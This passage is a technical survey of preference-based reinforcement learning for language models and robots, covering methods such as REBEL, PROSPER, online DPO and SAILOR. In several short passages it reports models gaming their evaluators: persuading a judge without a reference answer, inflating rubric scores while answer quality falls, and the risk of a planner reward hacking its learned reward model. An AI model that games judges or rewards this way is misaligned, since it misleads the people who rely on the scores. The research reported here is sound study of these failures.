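The team tested REBEL on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, REBEL's summaries beat human-written ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 67.4% for PPO and 53.7% for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on recorded choices without a separate reward model. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, REBEL and PPO were nearly tied, at 78.1% and 77.6%. REBEL's clearer advantage over PPO is that it runs faster and uses less memory. REBEL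 could use SPO's win rates as its rewards, and the paper extends the theory to preferences that form cycles, but these experiments all used ordinary rewards.

The compounding errors of behavioural cloning return in conversations because developers often train only the last reply, with earlier turns taken from recorded conversations. In use, the model has to continue from its own earlier replies, which may be worse or just different. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adapts REBEL to this problem. Its method, REFUEL, has the model talk to a simulated user, goes back to a randomly chosen turn, and plays out the rest of the conversation twice from there. The model uses the difference between the two final scores to learn which reply at that turn led to the better conversation. Resets, which are awkward for a real robot, are trivial here because the developer only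 has to feed the model part of the transcript.

GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of the original 8-billion-parameter model in 500 five-turn conversations. REFUEL's average win rate was 56.6%, against 54.2% for the best alternative training method. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, averaged 61.2%, but its lead shrank as the conversation went on, and by the fifth turn REFUEL was ahead, with a win rate of 58.6% against 55.4%. With 500 conversations, that three-point gap could be partly chance, and real users might behave quite differently from the simulated user, which was itself Llama-3.1-70B.

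### Language models as judges

Comparing every pair among eight outputs to one prompt takes 28 comparisons, whereas a reward model would need to produce only eight scores. People cannot do this for every prompt in a long training run, so in practice the judge has to be a model, and the policy picks up that model's faults. A win rate also measures only how the outputs compare with each other, so if all eight are bad, the least bad still gets the top reward.

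*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) examined 20 language models and found that eight favoured their own outputs, nine marked them down and three were close to neutral. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a more serious failure in self-play on maths problems, where models learned to persuade a judge that had no reference answer to check against.

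*Gained In Translation* (Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) introduced SP3F, a method for training a model to reason in languages such as Swahili. The model first trains on translations of English solutions. It then produces eight answers to each question, and the judge compares them in pairs. Because the judge may also be weak in the language, it sees an English reference solution that the model cannot see. Each answer's reward combines its win rate, as in SPO, with checks on the final answer, the format and the language.

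Across 18 languages, the SP3F model reached 61.9% accuracy, compared with 55.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was built from the same base model with about eight times as much additional training data. The same training without the judge reached 57.8%, so the judge accounts for about two thirds of the lead. It improved accuracy on maths but slightly lowered it on reading comprehension and general knowledge. The reference raised the judge's success at spotting the sounder reasoning from 47% to 60% when both final answers were wrong, but lowered it from 81% to 77% when both were right.

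Another way to get better judgements is to give the judge a checklist, or rubric, and have it compare answers on each item separately. But combining the results can still produce a cycle. If three answers rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on brevity, and C, A, B on tone, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A on two of the three criteria, the same cycle as with the three raters. In *Back to Blackwell* (2026), a project Swamy proposed, Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that judging items separately made cycles less common but did not eliminate them.

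SPO does not directly apply here. Suppose answer A is always more accurate, answer B is always shorter, and a policy must do well on both measures. If it moves second, it can copy its rival and tie on both. If it moves first, the best it can do is an even mix, and a rival that always answers A then beats it 75% of the time on accuracy. The order of play therefore matters, which it would not if the minimax theorem held. The mathematician David Blackwell studied such games in 1956 and asked how close a player can get to a target set of acceptable results.

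Zhang and colleagues' method, PROSPER, is designed to find the policy that does best on its weakest criterion against the strongest rival. It penalises the rival for differing greatly from a reference model, which yields a formula for the strongest rival, so there is no need to train one. For each prompt, PROSPER finds the criterion on which the policy is weakest and improves the policy with REBEL's regression.

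The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way and used a different language model to judge the results. The trained model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, rose from 42.4 to 49.2, while a method that combines the checklist into one weighted score reached 42.5. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, PROSPER raised the score from 37.1 to 55.4. But a version that asked the judge for one overall verdict scored 55.3, so the evidence for separate criteria comes mainly from Arena-Hard. The average over five other benchmarks fell from 72.6 to 71.7.

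If a checklist omits a criterion, handling the listed ones better cannot make up for it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), ordinary rubric-based RL raised a small model's score for covering the listed requirements from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score for answering appropriately fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

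## Why reinforcement learning helps: the 2025 papers on language models and robots

In the REBEL experiments, both methods that used a reward model beat DPO, which trains the policy directly on people's recorded choices. Other researchers had found similar gaps, and the developers of the strongest language models mostly trained a reward model first and then used RL. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why this two-step method helps when it starts from the same data as DPO. The final version appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

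### A detour that should gain nothing

A reward model can lose information about people's choices, but it cannot add any. Reinforcement learning produces new outputs, but the reward model scores them, so they add no new human judgements. The usual argument for practice, that a robot can learn to steer back after a mistake, also doesn't carry over easily to language models, which normally cannot delete what they have written.

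Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the two routes lead to the same policy. The proof relies on the fact that a policy can double as a reward model. Its score for an output y is the log of the probability it gives to y:

r(y) = ln π(y).

Suppose a model can give only two answers, A and B, and people prefer A three times in four. By Luce's rule, a separate reward model should score A higher than B by ln 3, or about 1.1. RL on that score, with a bonus for keeping the policy random, makes the probability of each answer y proportional to exp r(y), where r(y) is its score, so the policy answers A 75% of the time. Direct training applies Luce's rule to the policy's own log-probabilities and also gives 75%.

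For realistic models, the proof mainly requires that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, and that training finds the exact optimum at every stage. If the developer also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, as is usual, the network must be able to represent the ideal policy. The result holds regardless of the amount or variety of data.

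### The gap in practice

The team then trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens (words or pieces of words), keeping the two routes as similar as possible. The reward model started from the same supervised model as the policy and learned from the same set of roughly 93,000 human comparisons. Both routes used the DPO training objective. In the longer route, known in the paper as online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranked them. The top and bottom summaries then became a new training pair.

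GPT-4o compared each model's summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones. The version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to ICLR gives these win rates, in per cent:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
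| Online DPO from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO scored about six points higher at both sizes, with the same starting point and number of training steps. A second pass over the human data closed less than half of that gap. Online DPO is a simplified form of RL here, because the policy generates all its summaries before training instead of generating new ones as it improves. This makes the comparison cleaner but provides less evidence about full RL algorithms such as PPO.

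### Explanations that fell short

Swamy had helped to develop one possible explanation a year earlier. In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues studied how much of the space of possible outputs the data has to cover. DPO discourages drift from the reference model only on outputs in the dataset. If there are three possible answers and the data contains only two, DPO can shift probability to the third without penalty.

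Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage: the reference model must give a reasonable probability to every output that any policy might produce. RL checks the policy's own outputs against the reference model, so it needs coverage only for policies that stay close to that model. Their hybrid method, HyPO, adds this check to DPO without a reward model. It raised the win rate on Reddit summaries from 42.2% to 46.4% with the 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% with the larger one, but PPO still did better.

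In the 2025 paper, Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage is part of the answer but argue that it cannot be all of it, since HyPO did not close the gap and their own experiments used the same penalty for both routes. The second point is weaker than it looks because online DPO applies the penalty to summaries the policy has just written, the outputs that ordinary DPO neglects.

A policy may learn better from its own outputs. The team objects that the labels come from a reward model trained only on the old data, so in principle one could compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling anything. A subtler version of the explanation is that redundant examples make that policy easier to find, just as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even if it has only one solution. To test this, the team nearly tripled the number of training examples by adding new posts to the online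 stage, but the win rate hardly changed.

Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. To test this, the team built a narrower dataset, using only summaries from the supervised model and having GPT-4o choose the preferred ones. Online training still improved on the DPO policy.

The last rival explanation is that reward models are more accurate on unfamiliar outputs. To test this, the team used separate reward models, and policies doubling as reward models, to pick the best of up to 25 new summaries. The separate reward models made better picks, but they were also more accurate on held-out comparisons of familiar kinds of outputs, so unfamiliarity could not be the root cause.

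### The generation-verification gap

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an output is often simpler than producing a good one. For example, someone checking a route through a maze only has to see whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while someone looking for a route has to know which way to turn at every junction.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the reward model and the policy are networks of the same size and can express much the same functions. The paper also assumes, with some support from other research on deep learning, that large networks learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones. Training a reward model then finds a fairly simple rule for what makes a good summary, and RL searches for a policy that does well under that rule. Direct training uses the same amount of data to search among all policies, including those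 that would do well only under a very complicated rule.

Swamy and colleagues prove that direct training would give the same result as RL if a developer could restrict it to policies that are best under some simple reward function. This holds as long as the network can represent those policies. But they know of no practical way to impose the restriction except by training a reward model first.

Direct training cannot take advantage of a simple reward, even though a policy can double as a reward model, because a policy has to score each next token by everything that might follow. These scores are Q-values. In the maze, whether a left turn is good depends on the rest of the route. Working out Q-values from a reward function means solving the RL problem, and direct training has to learn that solution from the data.

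The summarisation experiments offer some evidence that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model did almost as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one at choosing among summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy. A larger reward model brought no clear benefit to a small policy.

The team also designed two tasks to remove the gap. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which need so little planning that writing them should be about as hard as judging them. Online DPO won 23.2% of comparisons, against 21.9% for the DPO policy it started from. The second task rewarded ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human summary that the model cannot see. A perfect judge would have to know that summary, and could then write a perfect answer by copying it. Online DPO scored 0.352, against 0.354 for DPO. A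 second pass of DPO reached 0.358, so higher scores were possible.

Both results fit the explanation, but neither rules out the alternatives. A dataset can cover far more of the possible two-word summaries than of the possible 53-token ones, so the coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap on the first task. On the second, the reward model has to infer a text that is missing from its input, so its scores are probably inaccurate, and training on them is unlikely to help much.

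### Predictions and a challenge

Swamy and colleagues predict that RL's advantage will be larger on tasks that need long-range planning, such as extended conversations, and will vanish with unlimited data, which would eventually determine what the policy should do in every situation. The March 2025 version of the paper reports a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points across different fractions of the dataset, larger than the six points in the later version's main comparison. The team took this to mean that even the full dataset is much too small for the gap to close. A shrinking gap would also have fit the theory, so this experiment barely tested it. A clear advantage for RL where judging outputs is as hard as producing them would count against the theory, as would no advantage on a long task where judging is much easier.

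Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenged one step of the argument in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An implicit reward model is a policy that doubles as a reward model. According to Swamy and colleagues, it is less accurate than a separate reward model because it has to learn something as complicated as how to generate good answers. Razin and colleagues prove that it can tell right answers from wrong ones without learning to generate the right ones. Their implicit model scores an answer by how much more probable it has become since training began. If the original model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, a hundredfold increase can be enough to distinguish it from wrong answers, but the model will still produce it only once in ten million attempts.

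They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit model was 99.3% accurate on new examples, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it generated no correct routes.

Razin and colleagues think the main weakness of implicit models is that they depend too much on exact wording. When the score of one answer rises, the score of a paraphrase may stay the same or even fall. In tests with six language models, separate reward models did better on paraphrased and translated answers, while implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code.

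This is a serious objection to the 2025 paper's explanation of why separate reward models are more accurate, but a weaker one to the broader claim about RL. A policy that recognises correct routes but never produces one shows that a policy can learn to judge routes from people's choices long before it learns to generate correct ones. RL could in principle close that gap, but only if its search finds a correct route.

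### Gains from random rewards

Some apparent benefits of RL do not come from information in the rewards. In 2025, researchers found that certain Qwen models became better at maths after RL with random rewards, which contain no information about the answers. "Heuristics Considered Harmful", a July 2025 post by Oertell, Zhan, Swamy and colleagues, used random rewards to test the training algorithms themselves. Random rewards favour no answer over another, so training with them should on average leave performance unchanged.

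That is what happened with REBEL and with RLOO, a simple method that compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others. PPO and GRPO both limit the size of updates by clipping them. GRPO, a popular method, omits PPO's critic and also rescales the rewards. Performance shifted considerably with both PPO and GRPO, and GRPO raised the score in one run and lowered it in another. Even in a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards the one the policy already preferred.

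*Spurious Rewards*, the paper that prompted the post, also attributes the gains to a bias in GRPO that strengthens a model's existing habits. Qwen's maths models often write solutions in a Python-like style without running any code, and they tend to do better this way. Strengthening this habit can raise test scores without teaching the model anything new.

### SAILOR: searching for corrections

If judging is easier to learn than acting, a robot could learn to judge outcomes from a few demonstrations and use that judgement while it works. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) developed such a method in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*. Swamy conceived the project and wrote most of the paper, which the machine learning conference NeurIPS selected as a spotlight.

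SAILOR starts with a diffusion policy, which turns random noise step by step into a short plan of movements. The team trains it by behavioural cloning, then trains three more models on a mixture of the expert's demonstrations and the robot's own attempts:

- The world model compresses camera images and the arm's position into a compact state z, and predicts how each action will change it.
- The reward model, R, learns to score states from the demonstrations above states from the robot's attempts, using the moment matching of Swamy's 2021 paper.
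- The critic, V, estimates the reward to expect after the end of a plan.

While the robot is working, it chooses each action as follows:

1. The diffusion policy proposes a plan of eight actions.
2. A planner tries 256 random corrections to the plan, and the world model predicts the states that each would lead to.
3. The planner gives each corrected plan the score Σₕ γʰ R(zₕ) + γ⁸ V(z₈), where h runs from 0 to 7 and γ = 0.997 slightly discounts later rewards. It uses the best corrections to guide the next batch, for six rounds in all.
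4. The robot carries out the first action of the corrected plan, observes the result and starts again.

The robot thus considers 1,536 imagined plans for every action it takes. For about the first fifth of its training practice, it follows the diffusion policy alone, so that the other models learn what the policy's mistakes look like. It then practises with the planner switched on. The team periodically retrains the diffusion policy on the planner's corrections, so the robot doesn't have to search for them again. Removing the early practice, the mixed data for the world model or this retraining made the results worse.

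Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks from the Robomimic, RoboSuite and ManiSkill benchmarks, such as opening a door and fitting a tool into a slot. The number of demonstrations ranged from one to 100, depending on the task. On every task and with every amount of data, SAILOR outperformed a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations. On three tasks, the team also gave the diffusion policy up to 200 demonstrations, which they describe as roughly 5 to 10 times as many. The diffusion policy's success rate levelled off after about 100 demonstrations and remained below SAILOR's.

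Collecting extra demonstrations takes human time, but SAILOR needs between 100,000 and 500,000 steps of practice, while the diffusion policy needs none. For a task with a limit of 200 steps, 500,000 steps means at least 2,500 attempts. Training for that long takes 36 hours on one high-end graphics processor. This is worthwhile in a simulator, but less obviously so in a kitchen where somebody has to put the objects back after every attempt. A version of inverse RL that updated the diffusion policy directly, without a world model, did worse than SAILOR even with five times as much practice.

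A planner that searches hard enough might find plans that score well only because the reward model is wrong, a problem known as reward hacking. The team raised the number of corrections per round to eight times the usual 256 and saw no drop in performance. But the search only adjusts an existing plan and looks eight steps ahead, which limits its chances of finding such errors.

Jain and colleagues attribute SAILOR's large advantage when demonstrations are few to the relative ease of learning to judge. That is plausible, but SAILOR also uses practice, prediction and search, and the comparison with diffusion policies does not show how much each contributes.

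### FOREWARN: screening a real robot's plans

In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on a real robot arm. Their system, FOREWARN, narrows 100 plans from a diffusion policy to six, and a world model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model trained to interpret these predictions describes the outcomes in words and picks the plan that best fits the instructions. Over 20 trials per task, FOREWARN raised the success rate from 30% to 80% for picking up a cup, from 20% to 70% for a bag of crisps, and from 10% to 70% for moving a fork into a bowl. A simple classifier did equally well on these tasks. But when the instructions changed, for example to warn that the cup's handle was oily, the classifier succeeded in at most 20% of trials, compared with 60% to 80% for FOREWARN. FOREWARN takes 3.7 seconds to choose a plan, and unlike SAILOR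 it cannot correct one, so the diffusion policy must propose at least one good plan.
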